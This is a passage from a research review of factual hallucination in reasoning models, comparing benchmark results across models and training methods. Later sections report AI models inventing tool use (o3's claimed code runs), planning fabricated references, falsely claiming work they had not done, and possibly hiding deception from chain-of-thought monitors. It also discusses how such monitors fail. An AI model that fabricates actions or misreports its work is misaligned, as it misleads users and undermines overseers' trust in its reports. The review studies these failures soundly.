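Yao and colleagues found that thinking raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on TriviaQA by 4 points, but in a test by Yin and colleagues it also raised the model's rate of invented tools from 5.1% to 8.8%. A net gain in accuracy can also hide losses, since thinking that corrected 10% of answers and spoiled 6% would still raise accuracy by 4 points. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compares Qwen3's two modes question by question on TriviaQA and uses the term "thinking-induced hallucination" for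 answers that are right without thinking and wrong with it. Some of these changes may be chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question even in one mode.

*HalluWorld* (2026) extends the comparison to much stronger models. Its questions are about a controlled world whose facts the researchers know. Turning on thinking lowered the error rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions about what it could read directly from the description, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about what would happen next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. Thinking made almost no difference on questions about uncertainty. The paper suggests that a longer chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to invent intermediate events. Some wrong predictions may instead be reasoning mistakes, because the model has to work out the answer rather than recall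 it.

Longer reasoning doesn't have a consistent effect either. When Kirichenko and colleagues increased s1.1's reasoning allowance from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on terms and entities that don't exist, reasoning models invented more overall but were better at abstaining when asked directly whether something existed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a lower hallucination rate at medium reasoning than at low, but it often exceeded the token limit at medium and high levels, which makes those rates less certain.

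### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Full pipeline, four models | SimpleQA accuracy | +0.6 to +4.7 points |
| Yao and colleagues | RL only, three models | SimpleQA accuracy | −3.8 to +0.6 points |
| Yao and colleagues | Distillation, five models | SimpleQA accuracy | −5.0 to +0.1 points |
| Li and Ng | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | −7.8 points |
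| *Beyond Reasoning* | RL for factual recall, three models | TriviaQA accuracy | +6.4 to +11.0 points |
| Song and colleagues | RL on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Refusal of unanswerable word problems | 30% → 8% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | RLVR stage of Tülu 3 | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Fell |
| Yin and colleagues | RL on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Invented or misused tools | Rose |
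| *HalluWorld* | Thinking on, Claude Opus 4.6 | Errors about what happens next | 20.1% → 25.2% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that growing evidence points to more hallucination in reasoning models, but that the effect of the full pipeline is still disputed. The table suggests that much of the dispute comes from differences in what studies measure. Most gains are in accuracy, which favours models that answer more often, while most losses are in abstention, which tests of unanswerable questions are designed to detect. A greater readiness to answer could produce both. Reporting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately on the same questions would show whether it does.

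The training recipe matters too, but recipes differ in data, number of training steps and settings as well as in their stages. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control these differences because they relied on released models. Their RL-only models may have done badly because of the particular mathematics training runs that produced them. Model size may matter for recall. Distillation lowered the average score over the two tests by 9.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but by only 2.0 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Size seems to matter less for abstention, where Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no improvement between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

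Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, applied a stricter standard, looking for evidence that a single change, with everything else held the same, improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability. None of the 58 sources they examined met it. This doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless. The finding also excludes calls to missing tools, which Yu and colleagues class as failures of action, not of fact. The results on tools and refusals are still evidence that rewards can encourage a model to answer when it shouldn't.

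Yu and colleagues describe the experiment they think is still needed to test the claim that rewards favour answering. Researchers would randomly assign different rewards to copies of one starting model, keep the data and computing budget the same, and repeat each run several times. They would then count hallucinations, useful answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions. The experiment by Song and colleagues comes fairly close, but it changed some of the training problems as well as the reward.

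The best-controlled results come from small models. Song and colleagues, Yin and colleagues and *Beyond Reasoning* all trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the Tülu 3 comparison goes up to 70 billion. The results for Claude show what thinking does in a finished model, but not how training changed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading laboratories keep their full training methods private, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the strongest models. The laboratories could do so by putting the same questions to the versions they save before and after each training stage.

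## Measurements of released models, from o1 to late 2026

Few people outside the leading laboratories can repeat their training, but anyone with access can test the finished models. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini compares both with o1, an older reasoning model, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
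|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |

The last two columns are calculated from OpenAI's accuracy and hallucination rates, assuming that both are shares of all questions. OpenAI doesn't say this, and describes the tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but the assumption fits its published figures best. Shares of attempted answers would add up to 100%, and o1's PersonQA figures add up to 63%. If the hallucination rate were a share of only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, o4-mini would have got 63% of all SimpleQA questions wrong, but OpenAI's later post on hallucination puts that figure at 75%.

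On PersonQA, o3 was right more often than o1 but also wrong twice as often, because it answered 92% of the questions while o1 answered 63%. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Whether o3 is an improvement depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer has no penalty, o3 is clearly better. If a wrong answer subtracts one point, o3 scores 26 and o1 scores 31. The two models tie when the penalty is about 0.7 points.

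OpenAI's explanation is that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. It calls the effect on SimpleQA minor, but o1 already attempted 91% of those questions, so there was little room for an increase. For o4-mini, OpenAI says that smaller models know less and tend to hallucinate more. That explains why o4-mini gave fewer right answers, but not why it attempted 84% of the PersonQA questions when it could answer only 36% correctly. A model that recognised it knew less would have abstained more than o1, but o4-mini abstained less. OpenAI concluded that finding the cause would take more research.

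On the 12 hardest settings of the grid-world test in *HalluWorld*, o3 had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 15.5%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both much newer, had rates of 17.1% and 17.8% with thinking on. The margin is small, but o3's lead is surprising given its PersonQA results. *HalluWorld* supplies the facts in a description, so a model has to read carefully but doesn't have to judge what it remembers.

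### Accuracy and abstention on AA-Omniscience

OpenAI's system card lists accuracy and wrong answers separately. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that also combines the two into one score. It had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries. The company's reason for building it resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument that grading without a penalty for errors encourages models, and the laboratories that train them, to attempt every question.

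The benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. In the terms used earlier, L is 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The company also reports accuracy, out of all questions, and a hallucination rate out of only the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

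If A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, the net score is 100 × (A − H × (1 − A)). Any two of these figures therefore determine the third, apart from rounding.

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026. It has 3,000 questions and leaves out those from the original that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The table gives their results per hundred questions, partly calculated from the published scores.

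| | Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | About 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | About 5 | About 22 |
| Partly right or not attempted | About 37 | About 10 |
| Hallucination rate, out of questions not answered correctly | 11% | About 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Fable 5.1 gives more correct answers than Carbon, but also about four times as many wrong ones. Carbon scores higher overall if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than roughly half the credit for a right one. Someone who checks every answer might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1.

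Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 46, so its accuracy must have been below 50%. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that small can't answer many such questions correctly, and it ranked first by leaving nearly all the others unanswered.

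Accuracy and hallucination rate didn't move together in the benchmark's first results. At launch, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, while the small Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, below 30%. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that doesn't reason at length, scored above larger variants of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a strong relationship between size and accuracy among models whose parameters are public. It attributed Claude Fable 5's lead at the time mainly to accuracy. Larger models seem to know more, but size doesn't reliably make them less likely to answer when they don't know.

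The company published 600 of the original 6,000 questions to help laboratories build more factual models, and there is little sign that developers have inflated their scores by training on them. Across 86 models tested on version 1.1, the average net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.991.

The company has also changed its main leaderboard, the Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. The index now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For a model with 60% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, one more guess would raise the expected combined score on these two parts only if it had a chance of about 77% or more of being right. If only accuracy counted, a guess with any chance of being right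 would raise the expected score. Developers that select models by this index therefore have some reason to prefer models that abstain, although the other 85% of the index may still favour models that attempt every question.

### Rises and falls within a family

Comparing a model with its predecessor from the same company removes some of the differences between companies. The results below all come from the original AA-Omniscience, and the denominator for each hallucination rate is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

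| Change of model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% → 55% | About 91% → about 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Up 4 points | 92% → 51% |
| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.4% → 67.2% | 63.6% → 72.6% |

Google's models improved first in accuracy, then in abstaining when they lacked an answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro at release, the same as for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly, but when it lacked the correct answer, it was just as likely to guess. Accuracy hardly changed with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the net score rose from 16 to 33 in later figures from Artificial Analysis, which means that wrong answers fell from about 40 to 22 per hundred questions. The Gemini 4 models continued the fall, although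 their figures of 11% and 4% come from the harder version 1.1 of the benchmark.

The small loss of accuracy suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro could largely tell which of its answers were bad. If it knew the same facts as Gemini 3 Pro, it withheld about 19 answers per hundred questions, and only about one of those would have been right. Withholding answers at random would have lost about 11 right ones. This result is contrary to the argument in *Incentives or Ontology?* that language models can't detect when they lack grounds. However, new knowledge may have hidden some of the loss, because right answers gained on some questions would offset right answers withheld on others.

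Hallucination rates in OpenAI's models rose and then fell within a few months. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 but had a higher hallucination rate. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% to 51% at maximum effort with Astra. Astra was also more accurate than Sol, despite being more cautious.

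In contrast, Anthropic's hallucination rate rose from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The increase looks large, but it amounts to only about two more wrong answers per hundred questions, along with about two more right ones. Artificial Analysis found that these cancelled out, leaving the net score unchanged. The increase looks large because the rate counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly. For Fable 5.1 that is only a third of all questions, so each additional error raises the rate about three times as much as it would if the rate covered every question. Claude Opus 5 shows a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that it scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience but answered more often when it was uncertain.

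A year earlier, when the benchmark launched, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest. By autumn 2026, two of Google's models had the lowest rates, and Anthropic's best model guessed on most of what it didn't know. A company's hallucination rates in one generation of models are evidently a poor predictor of its rates in the next.

### Long answers, with and without search

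Tests made of questions with one short answer don't cover most of what people ask chatbots to write. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested longer answers about law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation had an opening question and two follow-ups, which another language model wrote. Every question included an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

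To check the answers, a second language model extracted individual claims, looked up the cited works, and read the full text where it could. A claim failed if the reference was wrong or the cited work didn't support it. For example, one model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the benchmark requires answers that don't change over time. For programming, the researchers instead counted replies with at least one invented package, import or function.

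| Failure rate | GPT-5.2 with thinking | The same, with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | The same, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped both models on average, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search on legal cases, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it on coding.

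The 60% average for Opus 4.5 counts a true claim as a failure when the cited work doesn't support it, so it doesn't measure how much of what the model wrote was false. By the definition used here, such a failure is a bad citation and not a hallucination. The instruction to cite sources also pushes a model without search to produce references from memory. In a check of about 120 claims from ten answers, the automatic judge agreed with two human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim.

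On research questions, web search reduced wrong references by a larger proportion than it reduced claims that the cited work didn't support. Wrong references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because titles appear on many web pages, while a paper's details often appear only in its full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedic sources more often and GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, which may be why search helped Opus more.

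A reader who checks only that the references exist would therefore miss most of the remaining errors. Side claims in a right answer present a similar reward problem. A rater or program that confirms a paper's title without reading the paper doesn't reward a model for describing the contents accurately.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later in the conversation. Failure rates rose from turn to turn in the three subjects that required citations. They fell in coding, and Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to follow-up questions that narrowed to a particular function or bug.

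Search removes most of the difficulty of simple questions. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and web search, and about 3% of the benchmark's answers are thought to be faulty. Without search, o3 got about half of the questions wrong. Search changes the answers users see far more than any difference between o1 and o3 does, but it does not necessarily change how the model would answer from memory.

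A model that can search still needs memorized knowledge to choose its search terms. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP", meaning Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model without that knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and return a well-sourced answer about the wrong subject.

### More reasoning effort

Most recent reasoning models have an effort setting that lets users choose how long the model thinks. If longer thinking leads a model to accept unsupported answers, its hallucination rate should rise with the effort setting. Comparing effort settings, like switching the chain of thought on and off, tests the effect of reasoning while answering, not of the training behind it.

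Fan and colleagues varied the effort on legal questions without search:

| Model | Effort | Failed claims | Different references cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,073 |

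GPT-5.2 did much better with some thinking than with none, but additional effort had no consistent effect on either model. Opus 4.5 cited almost 50% more references at high effort than at low (last column), while the share of claims that failed barely changed. Its longer answers therefore probably contained more failed claims in total.

Thinking also made no meaningful difference for DeepSeek-V3.2, which failed on 75.8% of its output without thinking and 76.8% with it, averaged over the four subjects.

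Scores on short questions also changed little with more reasoning. On the original AA-Omniscience, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at the next higher setting. Its maximum setting was not in the top three, so its score there was at most 43. A one-point difference is too small to show that more thinking led to more guessing, and it could equally come from fewer right answers. On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy was 67% at its second-highest setting and 68% at its highest. These figures fit the earlier point that reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

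Fan and colleagues tested whether thinking changes how often a model says it doesn't know, using 350 short questions, some about obscure but real artworks, papers and facts and others about invented ones. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with thinking on, especially on the obscure items, while DeepSeek's model showed the opposite trend. Kirichenko and colleagues had found less abstention in the reasoning models they tested, but the GPT-5.2 result shows that this doesn't hold for every model. The difference presumably lies in how each model learned to respond when uncertain, which neither study can observe directly.

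In the same experiment, models abstained more readily on invented items than on obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training text contains a few traces of an obscure paper, enough to give a guess some chance of success, but none of an invented title. This is consistent with answer-match rewards, under which guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the guess might be right. Kalai's dissertation falls in the riskier group because it is a real work that few people write about.

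### Errors in ordinary use

None of these tests measures how often a typical user receives a false statement. Their designers chose difficult questions because easy ones no longer show differences between models. Fan and colleagues report that the GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, even without web access. The same family failed on more than half of its claims in *HalluHard*, which covered specialised subjects and required a citation for every claim. Someone who asks mainly about famous people and popular software will see far fewer errors than someone who asks for case law.

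OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides evidence closer to everyday use. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It then had newer models reply, and counted the replies that contained any factual error and those that repeated the flagged one. Astra gave substantially fewer replies with factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the flagged error. The improvement was greatest at very low reasoning settings.

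OpenAI warns that these error rates are far higher than those in ordinary use, because the test uses conversations in which a model had already made an error. This selection may also make the newer model look better than it is. Suppose two models each get a different 10% of conversations wrong. A test containing only the first model's errors would give it an error rate of 100% and the second a rate of zero, although they are equally reliable. OpenAI doesn't specify how many of the flagged replies came from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the size of this bias is unknown.

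Users, too, can flag only the errors they notice. Someone who asks for the title of an unfamiliar dissertation and gets a plausible but false one has no reason to flag it. A training signal based on such flags would miss these errors, as other approval rewards do, and so does a test built from them. The AA-Omniscience results don't depend on users noticing errors, and Astra also does much better than Sol there, which makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

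### What could have caused the changes

The change from o1 to o3 fits the idea that reasoning training rewards guessing, and the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra shows that a later reasoning model can guess less. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a particular reward. OpenAI trained both o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning, so even a clear difference between them wouldn't measure the effect of adding reinforcement learning.

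OpenAI doesn't explain in the Astra card why hallucination dropped. When discussing Astra's better alignment in general, it mentions improvements ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. Changing the grading would be consistent with the theory, but OpenAI doesn't connect that change to factual errors or describe what the graders rewarded. Because pretraining also changed, Astra might have stored more facts or been better at recognising gaps in its knowledge before reinforcement learning began.

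The timing slightly supports the claim that scoreboards shape behaviour. AA-Omniscience began publicly penalising wrong answers in November 2025. Within a year, the hallucination rate of Google's models fell from 88% to 11% or less, and OpenAI's newest model guessed far less than its predecessor. But the rates rose with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, which were released in the same period. Their developers may have cared more about accuracy, or may not have selected for this benchmark.

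Some scores reflect more than one model. Anthropic reroutes Fable requests flagged by its safety systems to one of its Opus models. Artificial Analysis recorded this in about 8% of its index tasks for Fable 5, including some AA-Omniscience questions. A small part of Fable's measured willingness to answer may therefore come from another model with different training.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show how hard it is to infer a model's training from its score. Google could have kept accuracy steady and nearly halved wrong answers by penalising errors during reinforcement learning. It could also have fine-tuned the model on examples that end in "I don't know", or trained it to compare several draft answers and abstain when they disagree. All three methods could give 55% accuracy and a net score of 33, but only the first changes the reward for a wrong answer.

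## Transcripts and internal measurements: invented actions, and whether the model knows

Marking an answer wrong doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact or had reason to doubt its answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty, whether a model says what it believes, from accuracy, whether the belief is right. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and leading models had a substantial tendency to lie when pressured to.

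If a model never learned a fact, rewards can explain why it answered anyway, but not the gap in its knowledge. If it had evidence against its own answer, a reward for giving that answer is a more plausible cause. Invented actions help distinguish these cases because there is often a record of what the model did.

### The prime number and the laptop

In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies AI systems, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. o3 gave a number that wasn't prime and claimed to have tested it with a program, although it had no tool for running code. When the user pointed out the error, o3 attributed it to a copying mistake instead of disclosing that it had run nothing. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

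Transluce reported 71 transcripts with claims of this kind. People conducted some of its conversations, and others were conducted by automated investigators, which are language models that talk to the model under test and try to draw out a chosen behaviour. The 71 cases show that o3 could produce fabrications repeatedly, but they don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one, because Transluce was looking for them.

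Transluce also tested other OpenAI models and found that reasoning models claimed more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to have run code. It warned against generalising from this comparison, which covered a narrow kind of request. The result is consistent with o3's readiness to answer on PersonQA.

### How training could produce invented actions

Transluce suggested that reinforcement learning may have rewarded guessing, as rewards for matching the correct answer do. This could explain why o3 offered a number at all. It explains the story about the program less well, because a reward based only on the final answer would give nothing extra for the story. A grader that reads the whole reply could reward the story if it made the answer more convincing.

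In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledges that reinforcement learning may teach models to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward. It doesn't identify particular training tasks that taught o3 to do so.

Transluce also hypothesizes that o3 may have often run code during training and then described what it had run. The same description would become false once the tool was missing, even if training had never rewarded a falsehood. However, Yin and colleagues found that a small model invented more tools after training on school mathematics without tools, so a habit of using tools can't be the only cause.

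Transluce also pointed out that OpenAI's system discards the chain of thought between turns. When a user asks how o3 found a number, its context contains the earlier messages but not the reasoning that produced the number. o3 could say that the reasoning is missing, but a plausible account of running a test is also a natural continuation of the conversation. Such an account would be a hallucination about the model's own past, and not necessarily a lie. OpenAI could test this explanation by keeping the earlier reasoning in context and counting how many invented accounts remain.

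### Was o3 playing a human role?

Some of o3's claims are hard to explain as attempts to earn reward. Users have reported o3 claiming to have spent an afternoon or a weekend reading a document it had processed in seconds. Hardly anyone would believe this, and a user who did would have little reason to like the answer more. But a person given the same task could have said it truthfully. o3 may have been making up what a human expert might say, using patterns from the human writing it learned to predict in pretraining. That would explain the claims even if training never rewarded them.

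The argument is weaker for the prime number. A user has more reason to trust a number that has passed a test, so falsely claiming to have tested it could raise the reply's score. Nor does improvisation alone explain why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 made fewer such claims, since they also learned from human writing. They may have had more training in how an AI assistant should describe itself, or less training that rewarded claims of success.

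The two explanations are compatible. Pretraining could supply the story about the laptop, and later rewards could make it more common or fail to remove it. A transcript from the finished model looks the same in each case.

### Plans to invent

A chain of thought can provide evidence that Transluce's conversations lacked. OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1-preview and o1-mini describes a user who had received a brownie recipe and asked for more references. The chain of thought contained the words "the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". The reply then listed twelve nonexistent references, with links and summaries, and didn't mention the limitation.

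This reasoning is stronger evidence of awareness than a false answer on its own. It contained a reason not to present the links as real, though it doesn't show that o1-preview had the right links and withheld them. In another case, the chain of thought compared "Magic", "Battle" and "Hope" as answers to a word puzzle and expressed uncertainty about "Magic". The reply gave "Magic" without any sign of doubt.

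To find out how common such cases were, OpenAI had GPT-4o read 102,443 of o1-preview's chains of thought and replies, all to synthetic prompts. It flagged 811 of them, or 0.79%:

| Reason for the flag | Replies | Share of all replies |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, with signs in the reasoning that the answer was wrong | 389 | 0.38% |
| Hallucination, without such signs | 183 | 0.18% |
| Confident answer despite uncertain reasoning | 18 | 0.02% |
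| Other, mostly harmless | 221 | 0.22% |

About two thirds of the flagged hallucinations therefore appeared to be intentional. That share may not hold for all of o1-preview's hallucinations, because the monitor was designed to detect deception and was unlikely to flag a false answer that the chain of thought treated as true. OpenAI reports that the monitor was 92% accurate on a small test set, but we can't work out from that how many of the 811 flags were right. If it had wrongly flagged 8% of honest replies, it would have flagged about 8,000 replies rather than 811.

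The intentional cases mostly involved requests for articles, books or websites that o1-preview couldn't look up. OpenAI found no case in which the model deceived a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request. OpenAI also suggests that training a model to prioritise user satisfaction could produce inaccurate answers. These cases are consistent with an approval reward, which may score a list of plausible references above an apology, but a habit of completing documents learned in pretraining would also produce references.

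### When the grader can't see the reasoning

Halstead and Westover looked for a reward that could favour false accounts of a model's work. They studied deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about its written rules. During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores the reply without access to the chain of thought. The reward model is in a similar position to the raters in Lang and colleagues' example, who couldn't see a failed installation, so it may favour a reply that hides a shortcut over one that admits it.

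Their test asked models to work through a program for factoring 6,340,427 without skipping any steps, then to say whether they had skipped any. The number is 1,861 × 3,407, so finding a factor this way takes well over a thousand divisions. In one conversation, o3-mini denied skipping any steps, although a summary of its reasoning included an acknowledgment that it had. Discarded reasoning can't explain this, because the reasoning and the denial were in the same turn.

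Halstead and Westover then compared o1 with o1-preview. They report that o1-preview had not gone through the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment. In about 150 attempts per model, across five versions of the prompt, o1-preview admitted its failure 60 times and falsely claimed success 61 times, while o1 admitted it 3 times and falsely claimed success 123 times. The remaining attempts contained neither statement or failed because of usage limits.

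The difference is large, and their explanation predicts it. But o1 may also have had more training of other kinds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden chain of thought. The request was also extreme, and Halstead and Westover mention that a model might treat an instruction to check thousands of divisors by hand as an invitation to pretend. A comment in the program implying that the number was prime made o3-mini more likely to give false assurances, perhaps because the model became more confident that the full procedure would give the same answer.

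### Rates from o3 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI later applied this kind of monitoring to real conversations. It counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, which includes invented tool results, facts and citations, overconfidence, and claims to be working in the background. The table gives the share of replies that counted as deceptive. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from OpenAI's GPT-5 card, and the others from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The tests may have changed between the two cards, so the fairest comparisons are between models from the same card.

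| Setting | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Browsing tool returns errors | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Question about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 34% | 54% or 89% |
| Coding tasks chosen to provoke deception | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |

GPT-5 improved on o3 in every row, after training that included rewards for admitting that a task was impossible. GPT-5.2 was less deceptive than GPT-5.1 in ordinary conversations but worse with missing images and on coding tasks. The higher of GPT-5.2's two missing-image figures comes from prompts with strict output rules, such as an instruction to give only an integer, which a model can't obey while also explaining that it sees no image. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 put following the instruction ahead of abstaining. OpenAI considers some of the coding failures arguably benign,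 because the model tried to build missing software from scratch instead of falsely claiming success.

The rates for ordinary conversations depend on the monitor's accuracy. On an internal dataset, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the GPT-5 monitor's flags were correct and that it caught 84% of deceptive replies. If deceptive replies were more common in that dataset than in ordinary traffic, fewer than 81% of the flags in ordinary traffic would be correct.

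Invented facts have proved harder to count than false reports of work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a method in which a new model writes a new last reply to past conversations, and the result is labeled automatically. The measured rate of fabricated facts rose with GPT-5.5, but OpenAI suspected that its removal of identifying details had caused false alarms. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast about 30% fewer misrepresentations of completed work and 10% less concealed uncertainty. It again played down a rise in fabricated facts, because the rate was very low and the judge for that category was known to be less precise. These doubts are reasonable, but they leave little basis for concluding that fabricated facts declined along with false reports of work.

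The GPT-6 Astra card reports larger improvements. At maximum effort, Astra misrepresented its coding work a quarter as often as Sol, and was a tenth as likely to fail to mention that its search tool was unavailable. OpenAI left out the instructions it normally gives its models to discourage such behaviour, so the difference should reflect the models themselves.

However, Astra is also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. A monitor that relies on the reasoning could therefore detect less deception even if Astra were just as deceptive. This is a smaller problem for the coding and search tests, which are scored on the final message to the user, than for identifying plans like the one behind the brownie links. A future model might invent the same links without writing down that it had no way to check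 them.

### Known and unknown names

Researchers can also look for evidence inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. They broke the model's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

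One group of features promotes declining to answer, and it is active by default when the model replies as an assistant. A familiar name activates other features that suppress this default. The model answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially switched on the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess, which shows that these features help cause the model to answer.

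The mechanism fails when the model recognizes a name but does not know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name seems to have been familiar enough to suppress the default, although the model had no suitable title to give.

Such an error is not a lie, because recognising a name gives the model no reason to think the title it produces is false. Lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain the error, since the model declines to answer about people whose names it doesn't recognise. The same mechanism could explain why models in Fan and colleagues' study abstained more readily on invented works than on obscure real ones. It would also fit DeepSeek-R1's false answer about Adam Kalai, a published researcher whose name probably appeared in R1's training data more often than the title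 of his dissertation. That is a guess, because R1 is a different model from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which doesn't reason at length.

The default of declining probably came from training after pretraining, because learning to continue text wouldn't by itself teach a model to refuse. If so, later training can make a model less likely to invent answers, and a reward for answering could presumably weaken that effect. Tracing a finished model can't show whether this happened, because switching a feature on shows only what the feature does now, not which reward or example produced it.

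### Detecting errors from internal activity

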